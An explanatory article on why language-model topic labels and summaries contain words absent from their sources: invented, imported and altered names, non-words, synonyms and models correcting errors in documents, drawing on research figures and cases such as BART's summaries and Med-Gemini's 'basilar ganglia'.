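# Invented Names, Non-Words and Synonyms in Labels and Summaries Written by Language Models

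## What it means for a label or summary to be supported by its source

A document collection, or corpus, is a set of separate texts that people handle as a whole, such as a newspaper's archive, a year of customer complaints, or the bills of several US congresses. Topic labels and summaries help people navigate a corpus. A topic label is a short phrase, such as "Medical bills", that names a theme or a group of documents. A summary gives the main content of one or more documents in fewer words. Large language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, now write many labels and summaries.

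Some of the words in labels and summaries written by language models do not occur in the source documents. Most of these words are harmless, such as "doctor" where the documents have "physician". A few are names with no connection to the documents, and occasionally one is a string that is not a word in any language. Anyone who checks these labels and summaries needs to know how such words get in, and when a document can support a word it does not contain.

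### Why older topic models never added words

Long before chatbots, researchers looked for themes in large collections with topic models, statistical programs that find words which tend to occur in the same documents. Blei, Ng and Jordan (2003), in *Latent Dirichlet Allocation*, introduced the best-known one, usually shortened to LDA. It starts from a fixed vocabulary, and a topic is a set of probabilities, one for every word in that vocabulary. LDA then assumes that each document came about in a simple way. Chance first settled the document's mix of topics, say 70% genetics and 30% statistics. It then filled each position in the text by drawing a topic from the mix and a word from that topic. The probability of word w at any position is therefore

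p(w | θ, β) = Σ_z p(w | z, β) · p(z | θ)

where θ is the document's mix, z runs over the topics, and β is a table with a row for each topic and a column for each vocabulary word. To fit the model, an algorithm runs this story backwards: it starts from the words and searches for the mixes and the table that could best have produced them.

LDA produces a list of topic words for each topic, which are the topic's most probable words. In *Introduction to Probabilistic Topic Models*, Blei fitted 100 topics to 17,000 articles from the journal *Science*, and one list began with "human", "genome", "dna" and "genetic". LDA doesn't title these lists, so readers have to work out the theme themselves. It also can't list a word from outside its vocabulary, which normally comes from the documents, because a word without a column in β has no probability.

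*BERTopic* (Grootendorst, 2022), a newer method, also takes its topic words from the text, although it uses a language model to help group the documents. The model turns each document into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning (an embedding). The method then groups documents with similar embeddings and picks out the words that best distinguish each group.

Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2024), in *Comprehensive Evaluation of Large Language Models for Topic Modeling*, checked whether topic words occurred in the source documents for three collections of short texts. With the original collections, every topic word from LDA, BERTopic and a neural topic model called TSCTM did. The researchers also enlarged the collections with altered copies, in which software had replaced 30% of the words with synonyms or guesses. TSCTM then produced words that the original documents lacked, such as "twelvemonth".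 These methods therefore depend on their starting vocabulary to keep such words out, because their algorithms can't distinguish them from words in the original documents.

### How a language model writes labels and summaries

A language model also has a fixed vocabulary, which its developers set before the user supplied any documents. It consists of tokens, which can be whole words, parts of words or single characters. At each step the model computes a probability for every token, given the prompt and what it has written so far, then picks one and repeats. According to *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-2 had about 50,000 tokens, Meta's Llama 3 has 128,000 and Google's Gemma 3 has 262,000. Many current vocabularies build on the 256 possible values of a byte, the basic unit of computer storage, so their tokens can be combined to spell any string. Documents in the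 prompt make the words they contain more likely, but they do not rule out others. The model can still write "physician" or "Watson", or join fragments into a string such as "dorffiefskee", which GPT-3.5 offered as a topic word for a set of Google News texts in experiments by Doi and colleagues.

Earlier labelling systems mostly retrieved candidate labels from a reference dataset and ranked them, according to *Automatic Generation of Topic Labels* (2020). A system that worked this way could not invent a label, though it could still choose a bad one.

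The simplest way to get topic names from a language model is with a single prompt. *Investigating Notable Metadata Practices in PyPI Libraries* (2026) describes the usual form, in which instructions that define the task and the output format are followed by the documents.

Large collections do not fit into one prompt, so people split them. Doi and colleagues used batches of 1,000 short texts and asked for five words per topic. In their parallel version, the model lists topics for each batch separately, then merges the lists using a prompt that contains no documents. In their sequential version, each prompt after the first contains a new batch and the topics from the previous one, so a topic word can come from documents that are no longer in the prompt.

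In *TopicGPT*, Pham, Hoyle and colleagues (2023) gave a model a sample of about a thousand documents, one at a time. For each document, the model either chose an existing topic or added a new one, written as a label with a one-sentence description. The team then merged near-duplicate topics and had a model assign topics to further documents, quoting a passage to support each assignment. The quotation helps a checker by showing where to look.

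Another common method is to group the documents first and ask the model only for names. In *TopicMerge*, Raffel, Chen and colleagues (2026) split a collection into many small clusters and picked a fixed number of documents from each, for example 32, chosen to be as different from one another as possible. The model wrote a label and a description for each cluster from these documents. It then decided which clusters belonged together from the labels and descriptions alone, without the documents. Finally, it wrote a new label for each merged cluster from the old labels and descriptions plus a fresh sample of texts.

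Some systems give the model even less. The labelling prompt in *DTECT* (2025), a tool for following topics over time, contains only a topic's top words and asks for a label of two to five words. In *Using LLM-Based Approaches to Enhance and Automate Topic Labeling* (2025), GPT-3.5 wrote labels from keywords, document summaries of 20 to 40 words, or both. GPT-3.5 had also written the summaries, so it could repeat a summary's mistake in the label without seeing the documents again.

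The source text of a label is the whole group of documents that the label is meant to describe, even if the prompt contained only 32 of them or a list of keywords. Readers will take the label as a description of the group, so a checker should test it against all of those documents. The actual prompt is still worth recording because it shows where a stray word could have come from.

The process is usually simpler for summaries, with the model given the document and asked to condense it. Summaries differ in how closely they follow the original wording. Boutkan (2019), in *Point-less*, defines an extractive summary as one made of relevant parts copied from the text. An abstractive summary uses the summariser's own words, and language models normally write this kind, so new wording is expected. *Get To The Point* (2017) introduced a summariser that could either copy a word from the source or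 generate one, and compared it with a system that could only generate. The generation-only system produced more new phrases, but that count included miscopied words and fabrications as well as good rewording.

### Absent words and unsupported words

An absent word is a word in the output that does not occur in the source text. An unsupported word is one whose content the source text neither states nor implies. The two overlap, but neither includes the other. Take this invented source text:

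> The council closed the swimming pool in March after inspectors found cracks in the roof. Swimmers now travel to the next town. Repairs will cost two million pounds.

Suppose a model labels it "Leeds pool shutdown and roof restoruction".

"Pool" and "roof" appear in the text. "Shutdown" does not, but the text supports it because the council closed the pool. "Leeds" is neither in the text nor supported by it. It is an imported name, a real city that the model supplied from its training. The pool may be in Leeds, but nobody could learn that from these three sentences. "Restoruction" is a non-word, so it has no settled meaning for the text to support. Most readers will guess "restoration" or "reconstruction", and both are close to the repairs that the text describes.

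Now suppose the label were "Two million swimmers". Every word occurs in the source text, and the label is nonsense.

A program can find words that are absent from the source by comparing strings, but finding unsupported ones takes a judgment about meaning. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) proposes a test for this, which is to put "According to the source" in front of a statement and ask whether an ordinary reader would agree. Fragments and labels must first be expanded so that they make sense on their own. In the paper's example, "he was 25 years old" becomes "George Harrison was 25 years old when 'Wonderwall Music' was released", which a reader can check against Harrison's date of birth and the album's release date. If a text reports that a pool shut down but doesn't say where, "According to this text, a pool shut down"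 passes, while "According to this text, a pool in Leeds shut down" fails. When a label covers many documents, the expanded statement has to be about the group, because a phrase that fits only one complaint out of five hundred is a poor name for all of them.

The test is harder to apply when the reader has to add something to the source. Rashkin and colleagues give the running times of the three *Lord of the Rings* films as 178, 179 and 201 minutes, and ask about the statement that the trilogy lasts 558 minutes. That total is correct but absent from the source, and the reader also has to know that these three films make up the trilogy. *Averaging Bias* (2026) includes a strict rule in a prompt for a model that judges summaries. The source must directly support or trivially entail every factual claim, rewording is acceptable, and doubtful cases count as unfaithful. Whoever applies this rule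 still has to decide which entailments are trivial.

The error rate a checker reports depends partly on whether they allow outside knowledge. In *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025) had annotators label 2,044 summary sentences from GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3-8B and several older models, with a separate class for sentences that can be confirmed only with outside knowledge. For example, one article reported that the golfer Jack Nicklaus had collected six green jackets, and the summary said he had won the Masters Tournament six times. That is correct, but to confirm it from the article, a reader must know that the Masters winner gets a green jacket. About 9% of the sentences fell into this class, although the newer models were instructed to stick to the passage. Another 15% were plainly unfaithful. For the same summaries, a checker who allows no outside knowledge would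 therefore report an error rate of about 24%, and one who allows it would report 15%.

### Faithfulness and truth

A label or summary is faithful if it agrees with its source text, even where the source is wrong. This differs from factual truth, which is agreement with the world, whatever the source contains. For example, a source might contain the invented sentence "Kilimanjaro, a snow-capped mountain in Kenya, attracts thousands of climbers every year." A summary that places Kilimanjaro in Kenya would be faithful to this source but factually false, because the mountain is in Tanzania.

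| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| **Supported by the source text** | "Kilimanjaro attracts climbers." | "Kilimanjaro is in Kenya." |
| **Not supported by the source text** | "Kilimanjaro is the highest mountain in Africa." | "Kilimanjaro is the highest mountain in the world." |

If a document wrongly says that Kilimanjaro is in Kenya rather than Tanzania, a summary that repeats the error is still faithful to the document. This case gets little attention in research, and Ding and colleagues assume that the document and the world do not conflict. In a collection of complaints or rumours they often do, and a label that silently corrected the documents would misdescribe them. Researchers disagree about the opposite case, in which a summary adds a true fact that is not in the document. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, accept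 background knowledge in a summary if it is correct and makes the summary better. Ji, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*, report that most of the literature is more cautious, because nobody can verify such additions from the source. The cautious view seems the right starting point for labels, because a label is a claim about what the documents contain, and a true fact from elsewhere can still send a reader to the wrong documents.

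Researchers often call both kinds of failure "hallucination", which obscures the difference. In *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) give the example of a passage that places Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street. Asked where Holmes lives, a model replies that he is fictional and has no real address. A summarization researcher might mark this as an error because it contradicts the passage, while a researcher in general question answering would accept it. Liu, Gangal and colleagues propose stating, before judging an answer, whether it will be checked against a document, a database or the real world, and which of these takes precedence when they disagree.

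### Contradicting the source and adding to it

Unfaithful output contains two kinds of error, usually called intrinsic and extrinsic, terms that go back to Maynez and colleagues. An intrinsic error misrepresents material in the source, while an extrinsic error adds material that is not there. One of their test articles reported that Zac Goldsmith had won his party's nomination for the London mayoral election, with Sadiq Khan as his likely main rival. One summariser wrote "Former London mayor Sadiq Khan", which is an intrinsic error because it wrongly combines Khan, London and the office of mayor, all of which are in the article. Another wrote "Nigel Goldsmith", where "Nigel" is an extrinsic error. A third gave the year of the election as "2016", which is correct but still extrinsic because the article did not contain it.

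Ji and colleagues made the definitions more precise: intrinsic output contradicts the source, while extrinsic output can be neither confirmed nor refuted from it. Output of either kind can be true or false. A summary that placed Kilimanjaro in Tanzania would contradict the source sentence above but be correct. An extrinsic error often introduces a word that is absent from the source, so comparing the output's words with the source's may catch it. Many intrinsic errors reuse the source's own words, so this comparison misses them.

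The later paper *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) uses the terms differently. There, "intrinsic" describes output that is inconsistent with the input, including content that the input merely fails to support, and "extrinsic" describes output that is inconsistent with the model's training data. An addition to a summary that Maynez and colleagues would count as extrinsic can therefore be intrinsic in *HalluLens*, so rates from the two papers are not comparable.

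Researchers use "factuality" even less consistently. Maynez and colleagues use it to mean agreement with the world, while Ji and colleagues point out that other researchers use it to mean agreement with the source. Doi and colleagues use it for the share of topic words that occur anywhere in the documents. Replacing the documents' word "physician" with "doctor" therefore lowers the score, while "two million swimmers" gets a full score because each of its words occurs somewhere in the documents.

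## Names that are invented, imported or altered

A name, unlike a word such as "physician", rarely has a harmless synonym. If a summary names the wrong town or person, a reader who searches the collection for that name will find the wrong documents or none.

### Wrong names, and right names in the wrong place

Many of the best-documented examples come from BART, a summariser that researchers used widely around 2020. The usual version had learned to summarise from XSum, a set of about 227,000 BBC articles, each with a one-sentence summary by a BBC journalist. Cao, Dong and Cheung (2021), in *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, checked the names in its summaries one by one. One article marked the anniversary of the siege at Sydney's Lindt Cafe, but BART placed the siege at "the Waverley cafe". This name is invented because no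 siege took place at a Waverley cafe, although Waverley is a real part of Sydney. Another article was about a chameleon abandoned in Marl Park. BART correctly put it in "a Cardiff park", but the article does not mention Cardiff, so the name is imported.

Newer models alter names too. In *Understanding LLM Behavior in Multi-Target Cross-Lingual Summarization*, Ryu, Liu and colleagues (2026) had recent open models summarise English news articles in 24 other languages. One article reported that the football club Hibs would face Falkirk in the Scottish Cup semi-finals. The German summary named the cup correctly, but the Turkish one called it the "Champions Cup".

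A program that looks up every name in the source text will flag all of these, but it will miss a name that is in the source and attached to the wrong person or event. Christopher Huxtable, from Swansea, died when a power station collapsed, and BART wrote of the "Swansea Bay Power Station collapse", though the power station was not in Swansea. In late 2024 a feature on Apple's phones that condensed news alerts made several mistakes of this kind. It turned a *New York Times* headline about an arrest warrant for Netanyahu into "Netanyahu arrested", as Willison (2024) recorded on a programming blog. It also falsely reported that the murder suspect Luigi Mangione had shot himself, according to City AM's *Apple to fix AI tools after being accused of ‘misleading’ headlines*.

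| Kind | In the source text? | What gives it away |
|---|---|---|
| Invented name | No | A search finds nothing that fits the story |
| Imported name | No | A search finds something real, and the source has no other name in that role |
| Altered name | Not in that form | The source has a similar spelling, or a different name in the same role |
| Right name, wrong place | Yes | The source connects the name with something else |

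The search isn't decisive, because Cao's annotators counted a name as false when they found nothing online to confirm or refute it, and many real streets, small firms and private people aren't mentioned there. Whether a name is altered or imported can also depend on the text the model received. In January 2025 Apple's feature produced an alert that "Brazilian tennis player, Rafael Nadal" had come out as gay. Nadal is Spanish, and the story was apparently about the Brazilian player Joao Lucas Reis da Silva, according to the BBC's *Apple AI alert falsely claimed Luke Littler had already won darts final*. "Nadal" is an altered name if the text the model received included Reis da Silva's name, and an imported one if it mentioned only a Brazilian tennis player.

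### How many of the added names were true

Cao and colleagues checked the 2,838 names, dates and numbers in 800 summaries written by BART. The source articles supported 67.7% of them. Another 15.5% were true but did not follow from the article, 14.8% were false or impossible to confirm, and 1.9% misrepresented something in the article. About half of the names, dates and numbers that BART added were therefore true, although researchers before 2021 had commonly assumed that anything a summariser added was an error.

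To tell the two apart automatically, the team compared two probabilities for each name:

prior = P(name | rest of the summary)

posterior = P(name | rest of the summary, source text)

The posterior, a name's probability given the article, averaged 0.76 for supported names, 0.60 for true additions and 0.13 for false ones. A true addition like "Cardiff" can thus be quite probable even when the article doesn't mention it, since this article quoted RSPCA Cymru, a Welsh animal charity. "Waverley" was closer to a guess. A simple classifier that used the prior and posterior probabilities, along with whether the name occurs in the article, separated true names from false ones with 91% accuracy. The occurrence check alone was 81% accurate.

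The occurrence check did almost as well as the classifier at judging whether the article supports a name at all, scoring 92.9% against 93.1%. The check's score is slightly inflated because the team had set aside the misplaced names, which the check would have missed.

The 30% rate of unsupported names in BART's summaries is not a reliable estimate for current models. In roughly 150,000 of XSum's 204,000 training examples, the journalist's summary sentence contains a name, date or number that the article lacks, so BART in effect learned to add them. Cao and colleagues traced many of BART's factually correct additions to XSum rather than to the larger body of text BART was first trained on.

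### Copying against recall

When a model writes a name, both the source text and the training data affect the probability of each token. One article in Cao's collection mentioned only "Mr Juncker", but BART wrote "European Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker". The article raised the probability of "Juncker" after "President", while what BART had learned about him in training raised the probability of "Jean-Claude".

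*Context Copying Modulation* (2025) summarises what researchers think happens inside the network during copying and recall. Copying relies on attention heads, components that carry information from earlier positions in the text to the current one. Some heads find an earlier occurrence of the token just written and raise the probability of the token that followed it. Recall draws on associations stored during training, probably in the feed-forward network, another part of each layer. *To Copy or Not to Copy* (2026) reports that copying is easier to induce than recall. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) describes experiments in which heads switched between supporting copying and supporting recall after a slight change in how strongly text and memory conflicted, so an engineer may not be able to prevent recall by switching off a fixed group of heads.

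Models rely more on what they learned in training when the subject is familiar. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026), each one-unit increase in a subject's log-popularity cut the odds that a model would follow the text rather than its training by 31–40%. A Llama model followed the text 85% of the time when its stored knowledge was weak and 54% when it was strong. These tests deliberately prompted the model to use both sources, for example by having it commit to its own answer before it saw the conflicting text. A plain request for a summary doesn't do this, so stored knowledge probably has less influence there.

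A summary that named Nadal instead of Reis da Silva used the far better-known name. In experiments with changed names in *Bias in News Summarization* (2023), summarisers sometimes wrote the original name, or added a first name where the article had only a surname. Familiar names need not be English. *NameBERT* (2026) examined the wrong names that GPT-4o gave in answer to about a thousand factual questions, without any source text, and found that their mix of nationalities was close to that of the right answers.

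Another weakness of long or rare names is that the model has to copy them in pieces. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "waxwing", which a model may process as "w", "ax" and "wing". The paper identifies two sets of attention heads that copy text. One copies the exact next piece, and the other copies the meaning of a whole word, which the model can then express in different words or another language. With the 32 strongest piece-by-piece heads disabled, Llama-2-7B paraphrased text it was asked to copy exactly, changing "my comments to his lines" to "my comments on his lines". In other tests, it could still copy lists of ordinary English words but failed on random strings.

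An unfamiliar surname is more like a random string than an ordinary word, because training has given the model little meaning to copy. If exact copying weakens partway through, the model may finish the name with more likely pieces. Feucht and colleagues did not test this on misspelled names, but the errors in *Towards English* (2026) are consistent with it. In that paper, a translation system for English and Mizo, a language of north-east India, had to keep 842 names, dates and case numbers from legal texts unchanged. It reproduced 814 exactly, dropped 13 and changed 15. "Practices" became "Practises", and "District Councils" lost its plural. The system also changed "Criminal Procedure Code, 1973" to "Code of Criminal Procedure, 1973". The new wording is the statute's proper title, so this change looks more like recall than a spelling error.

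Misplaced names need a different explanation, because the model has copied them correctly. To work out who loves pie from "Pete loves jam and Ann loves pie", a model has to link Ann to pie. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) studied these links in nine open models by copying internal states from one prompt to another and checking which answer the model gave. Earlier work with two or three such pairs had suggested that models use position, answering "Ann" because pie is in the second pair. In lists of 20 pairs, position worked well at the beginning and end. In the middle, the position signal overlapped with those of neighbouring pairs, and in one small model it accounted for only about 20% of the behaviour. Models compensate by using other links, such as one from the word "pie" itself to "Ann". Models probably misplace names most easily when a document reports many people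 and events in parallel, as minutes and match reports do.

### When the wrong item appears inside the model

Ryu and colleagues examined when an error arises inside a language model. A model passes each position in the text through a stack of layers, and normally only the last layer's result becomes a word. The researchers converted every layer's result into word probabilities, as though the model had stopped there. They then identified items in the summary that appeared in neither the source text nor a reference summary, and added up the probabilities of those items' tokens at each layer.

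In Qwen3.5-2B, the probability of the wrong items began to rise around layer 20 and jumped at layer 23. The jump came at layer 29 in Qwen3.5-9B and at layer 35 in Tiny-Aya-Global. In each model, words of the target language and of the summary first became readable at these same layers. The probability of items that the summary wrongly left out stayed near zero at every layer.

This suggests that the error forms while the model is selecting its output words, rather than in an earlier misreading of the article. However, correct words also became readable only in these layers, so the timing does not distinguish errors from correct words. The team found the items with a software library that recognises numbers, units and dates, rather than people or places, so the study's evidence on names is limited to examples such as the Champions Cup.

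The team also tried shifting the internal state of Qwen3.5-2B, just before layer 23, towards its state when it summarised in English. An LLM judge's rating of how well the summaries agreed with the source rose from 3.05 to 3.25 for Korean but fell from 1.34 to 1.19 for Georgian. So these layers do affect the summaries, but the shift doesn't improve them in every language.

Both Qwen models gave the wrong items high probability, whereas false names in Cao's data stood out because their probability was low. The two studies measured different things, but a checker should not treat a model's high confidence as a sign that a name is right.

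### Nationality and other traits inferred from a name

A person's name can also lead a model to add unsupported details about them. Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *When Do Pre-Training Biases Propagate to Downstream Tasks?*, gave BART a text about Jung Lee, a French writer born in Paris. BART's summary described Lee as "one of South Korea's best-known writers". BART imported the name "South Korea", which contradicts the text.

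To test whether changing a person's name changes the nationality given in a summary, researchers took Wikipedia biographies that state a nationality and replaced each person's name with that of someone from another country. When the French sprinter Antoine Richard became Naoki Tsukahara, the summariser BART wrote that he "was born in Tokyo, Japan". About 13% of BART's summaries gave the nationality associated with the new name. The rate was 27% for Asian names, 13% for European names, and under 4% for names from the Americas and Africa. PEGASUS, which copied longer stretches of the source, made this error in fewer than 5% of cases, even for Asian names.

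To check whether the pattern came from BART recognising famous people, the team repeated the test with names from outside Wikipedia. The pattern held, with 2% for France and 32% for Vietnam. They also had BART complete the sentence "[Name] is a citizen of". The countries it predicted most reliably from a name alone tended to have the most errors in summaries (a rank correlation of about 0.8). Retraining only a small part of BART for summarisation, instead of all of it, halved the overall rate but left the pattern across countries much the same. *AdvSumm* (2025) later used a different training method to lower the rates for Asian countries, though rates rose slightly for a few pairs of countries.

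Errors about a named person do not always come from the name. Zhu, Wang and Sui (2024), in *Reducing Hallucinations in Entity Abstract Summarization with Facts-Template Decomposition*, describe a summary that called the Swede Peter Wichers an American, which they attribute to the phrase "from Atlanta and Baltimore" in the source. A checker can tell whether the name or the source's wording caused an error by changing the name and generating the summary again.

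BART and PEGASUS are old, so their rates are weak evidence about current models. More recent evidence concerns other cues. AI Forensics' *On-Device Foundational Biases* (2026) tested the Apple model behind the news alerts on 70,000 short texts in which a pronoun could refer to people in different professions. In 77% of cases the summary assigned the pronoun to one of them, and 67% of those assignments followed gender stereotypes. In 900 other ambiguous scenes, the model invented a connection 15% of the time, compared with 6% for Google's smaller Gemma3-1B.

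A summary can also treat people unequally without adding anything to the source. When the same project varied the main character's ethnicity in news stories, Apple's summaries mentioned it for 53% of white characters and 89% of Asian characters, according to The Decoder's *Apple Intelligence pushes hallucinated stereotypes to millions of devices unprompted*. Neither a word check nor a test of support would catch this, because the difference appears only across many summaries.

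### When the summary corrects the document

In the Jung Lee example, the model's wrong associations conflicted with a correct text. *Harmful Factuality* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies the reverse case, in which a model corrects errors in the text. For example, a student's essay calls Confucius a US philosopher, and the model calls him Chinese.

They planted false names in 1,000 Wikipedia texts in two ways. The "soft" method turns a name into an embedding v and adds random noise:

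v̂ = v + α·δ, with δ drawn from N(0, I)

It then substitutes the vocabulary token whose embedding is closest to v̂. With α = 0.1, the setting in most tests, "Einstein" might become "Bohr". In the "hard" method, a language model picks a plausible substitute of the same type, such as Isaac Newton for Albert Einstein. Each tested model received the altered text with the instruction "Summarize the given text." A program counted a correction whenever the summary contained the true name and not the substitute.

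GPT-4o restored the true name in 5.35% of cases with soft swaps. In 83% of cases, the summary included neither the planted name nor the true one. GPT-4o restored the true name in about a third of the remaining cases. The last column of this table gives this share for every model.

| Model (soft swaps) | True name restored | False name kept | Both appear | Restored, among names covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
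| GPT-4.1 | 5.88% | 10.57% | 1.36% | 33% |
| GPT-4o | 5.35% | 10.66% | 0.65% | 32% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2.81% | 11.42% | 0.52% | 19% |
| o1 | 3.88% | 11.03% | 0.84% | 25% |
| o4-mini | 7.65% | 10.01% | 0.93% | 41% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.78% | 17.95% | 1.10% | 20% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 2.84% | 17.51% | 0.77% | 13% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1.88% | 29.70% | 0.91% | 6% |

Larger models corrected more. This trend is clearest in the Llama models because their sizes are public, and it is steeper in the last column than in the first. The small o4-mini is an exception, with the highest rate.

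GPT-4o seems to restore names more often when they appear early in a text. It restored 11.81% of the names in the first quarter, 2.35% in the middle half and 0.97% in the last quarter. Part of this difference arises because summaries draw mostly on the beginning. Among the names the summaries covered, the shares were about 41%, 31% and 21%, which reduces the gap between the first and last quarters from twelvefold to twofold. Across all names, covered or not, the rate was highest, at 20.51%, for those central to the text's theme, which are also the most likely to end up in a label.

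Hard swaps were less likely to prompt a correction. GPT-4o restored the original name in only 2.11% of them, or about a tenth of those it covered. One likely reason is that a well-chosen false name reads naturally, while the soft method squeezes a name of several words into a single token, which can look garbled. Real documents contain both garbled names and plausible mix-ups, so neither figure is a general correction rate.

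Some of the apparent corrections may not involve recall, because the model could have copied the true name if a later mention still had it. When Li and colleagues left out names that occurred more than once, GPT-4o's correction rate for hard swaps in the first quarter fell from 4.39% to 1.67%.

The team also tried adding the instruction "Only use the context and knowledge in the given text", followed by a ban on using the model's own knowledge. With soft swaps, this roughly halved the rate of correction for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and it is easy to add to any prompt for labels or summaries. All the models tested date from 2024 and 2025, but larger models corrected more, so there is little reason to assume that newer models have stopped.

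### When a correction helps

A correction helps when the error was introduced between the event and the document, and the reader cares about the event. In *Better Retrieval, Worse Robustness* (2026), for example, speech recognition changed "Patal" in the title *Hanuman Patal Vijay* to "Patil", and that one-letter error caused some of the question-answering systems that relied on the transcript to fail. Someone who summarises recorded meetings would want the correct name restored.

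A language model may struggle to repair a damaged name it hasn't learned. *Cleaning or Recalling?* (2026) tested how well models repair damaged names in a table of hospital records. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's repair score (F1, where 1 is perfect) was 0.88 with the original names but 0.16 when made-up syllables replaced them. It still detected damaged entries fairly well with the made-up names, scoring 0.73. In a summary, the risk is that a model may treat an unfamiliar name as damaged and replace it with a better-known one.

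Correction does harm when the document is being studied. A teacher needs to see that the student got Confucius wrong, and a lawyer may need the title of a statute as the court wrote it. In a collection of complaints, the fact that many customers blame the wrong company may be the main finding. A document can also be newer than the model's training. If a minister has left office since then, a model that "corrects" the successor's name replaces a true statement with an outdated one.

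A summary can often give a name as it appears in the documents, followed by the likely correction, for example "Patil (probably Patal)". Labels have no room for both, so they should keep the documents' version, which a search of the collection will find.

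## Non-words, synonyms and broader terms

Models occasionally write a non-word instead of the more usual mistake, a real name used wrongly. For example, GPT-3.5 gave Doi and colleagues the topic word "dorffiefskee". It appears in none of the roughly 11,000 news texts, averaging five words each, in the prompts, and it has no recognisable root to suggest what it was meant to be.

### How a model assembles a non-word

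Some earlier summarisers could rarely write non-words. Boutkan used one that either chose each word from a list of 50,000 whole words or copied it from the source, so it could write a non-word only if the list or the source contained one.

Current models build many words from several tokens. *Broken Words, Broken Performance* (2025) gives the example of "Ostriches", which becomes "O", "str", "ich" and "es". Nothing checks that the tokens together spell a word. If a model picked "ong" after "str", it would have written "Ostrong" and would continue from there.

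This can happen with familiar words too. A model often has a single token for a common word but can also spell the word out in smaller tokens. *Say Anything but This* (2026) compared the number of tokens words had in a model's input and in its output. The number stayed the same in about 78% of cases, rose in 19.7% and fell in 2.3%. Models often split words that they had a single token for, and each split adds a step where the model can pick a wrong token.

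In some non-words, the wrong token is visible. *Language Models are Lazy Poets* (2026) examined 1.1 million English poems that 16 open-weight models wrote from text prompts. OLMo models wrote "unwavsystem" and "donsystem", apparently because they had picked the token "system" where "unwav'ring" and "don't" have an apostrophe. Other non-words combine sensible parts in a way that nobody uses. Qwen models wrote "unrelentless" in 20 poems, and GPT-OSS wrote "a dimened room", where "dimened" may be a misspelling of "dimmed" or a new word. Twenty poems are very few out of 1.1 million, and odd words are more acceptable in poetry, so non-words are probably even rarer in English labels and summaries.

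### Evidence from other languages

The best counts are for Irish, a language with far less training text than English. *Synthetic Fluency* (Castilho, Fitzsimmons and colleagues, 2025) counted only the nouns and verbs that ChatGPT 4.0 and its smaller version, 4.0 Mini, invented when translating two technology articles and a TED talk from English. ChatGPT 4.0 invented 21, or 0.86 per 1,000 tokens, and Mini invented 52, or 2.14 per 1,000. These rates apply to difficult material, because the team chose the texts to provoke inventions. In a pilot test, scientific and medical texts had produced invented words and general news had produced none.

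Most of the inventions have a traceable origin. For "windmill", Mini wrote "gaothmhoill", which joins the Irish for "wind" to "moill", a word that resembles "mill" but means "delay". For "we sequenced", ChatGPT 4.0 added a correct past-tense ending to the noun "sraith", meaning a series. ChatGPT 4.0, the better model, invented fewer words than Mini, but a larger share of them looked like real Irish: 15 of its 21 inventions followed the rules of Irish word formation, compared with 21 of Mini's 52. A few inventions filled a gap in the vocabulary, such as "micririaltóir", a reasonable attempt at "microcontroller", for which the researchers found no official translation.

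Chatzikyriakidis and Natsina (2026), in *LLMs Got Rhythm?*, found a similar mix in Greek poems. Claude 4.5 invented many words, most of which a reader could understand. For example, it formed "πυραφί" ("fire-coloured") on the pattern of "χρυσαφί" ("gold-coloured"). A few, such as "τσίγκλο", sounded Greek but suggested no meaning. GPT-4o invented few words of either sort. The paper gives no counts. In these tests a program returned each poem to the model until its rhymes were correct, and the researchers suspect that this led models to invent a word when no existing one fitted. A labelling prompt that requires exactly one word per theme may have a similar but weaker effect.

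Models invent labels much more often when training data are very scarce. *CWoMP* (2026) reports on GlossLM, a model that assigns grammatical labels to the parts of words in little-documented languages. Across seven languages, 4.27% of its labels were not in its training vocabulary. In Gitksan, an Indigenous language of Canada with a handful of training sentences, the figure was 44.84%. These are grammatical labels, such as "PST.UW" instead of the correct "PST.UNW", so the percentages are not rates of invented words.

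When working in groups, newer models may also coin words more readily than older ones. Kim, Jeon and Lee (2026), in *KoAGE*, reconstructed situations in which Korean speakers had coined a word. Four copies of a model discussed each situation over twelve episodes, without being told to name it. At least two of the four came to share a name in none of the GPT-3.5 Turbo runs, 20% of the GPT-4o runs and all of the GPT-5.6 sol runs. The experiment did not involve labelling, but a coinage could spread in the same way through a labelling system that passes its labels from prompt to prompt.

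### "Basilar ganglia"

The cases above all began with text, but a well-known medical one began with an image. In 2024 Med-Gemini, a family of medical models from Google, wrote a report on a head CT scan that described an "old left basilar ganglia infarct". An infarct is tissue that has died for lack of blood, but the brain has no basilar ganglia. It has basal ganglia, which help to control movement, and a basilar artery, which supplies the brainstem.

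The phrase appeared in a research paper and in Corrado and Barral's *Advancing medical AI with Med-Gemini* (2024), the blog post that announced the models. According to The Verge's *Google's healthcare AI made up a body part* (2025), the neurologist Bryan Moore pointed out the mistake, and Google changed "basilar" to "basal" in the post without comment. After Moore complained publicly, Google restored "basilar" and added a caption describing it as a common mis-transcription of "basal" that Med-Gemini had learned from its training data.

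If that is right, people or their dictation software made the error first, and the model repeated it while describing an image. Michael Pencina, chief data scientist at Duke Health, told The Verge that a hallucination was much more likely than a typo. Both explanations can be true, because a model can learn a bad phrase from its training data and then use it to describe a scan that doesn't support it.

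"Basilar ganglia" is an invented name rather than a non-word, because "basilar" and "ganglia" are both real words. A spell checker that tests one word at a time will accept it, so anyone checking technical material should look up the whole term.

### Is it really a non-word?

An unfamiliar string may also be a rare name, a new coinage, a foreign word or a typing error copied from the source. It may also come from the checker's own software. *Language Models are Lazy Poets* listed the words that only one family of models had used, and the list for GPT-OSS included "eting", "oes" and "trem". The model had written "fle-eting", "ech-oes" and "trem-ble", with hyphens to mark the rhythm, and the paper's text processing had split the words at the hyphens. The model's raw output is therefore the first thing to check.

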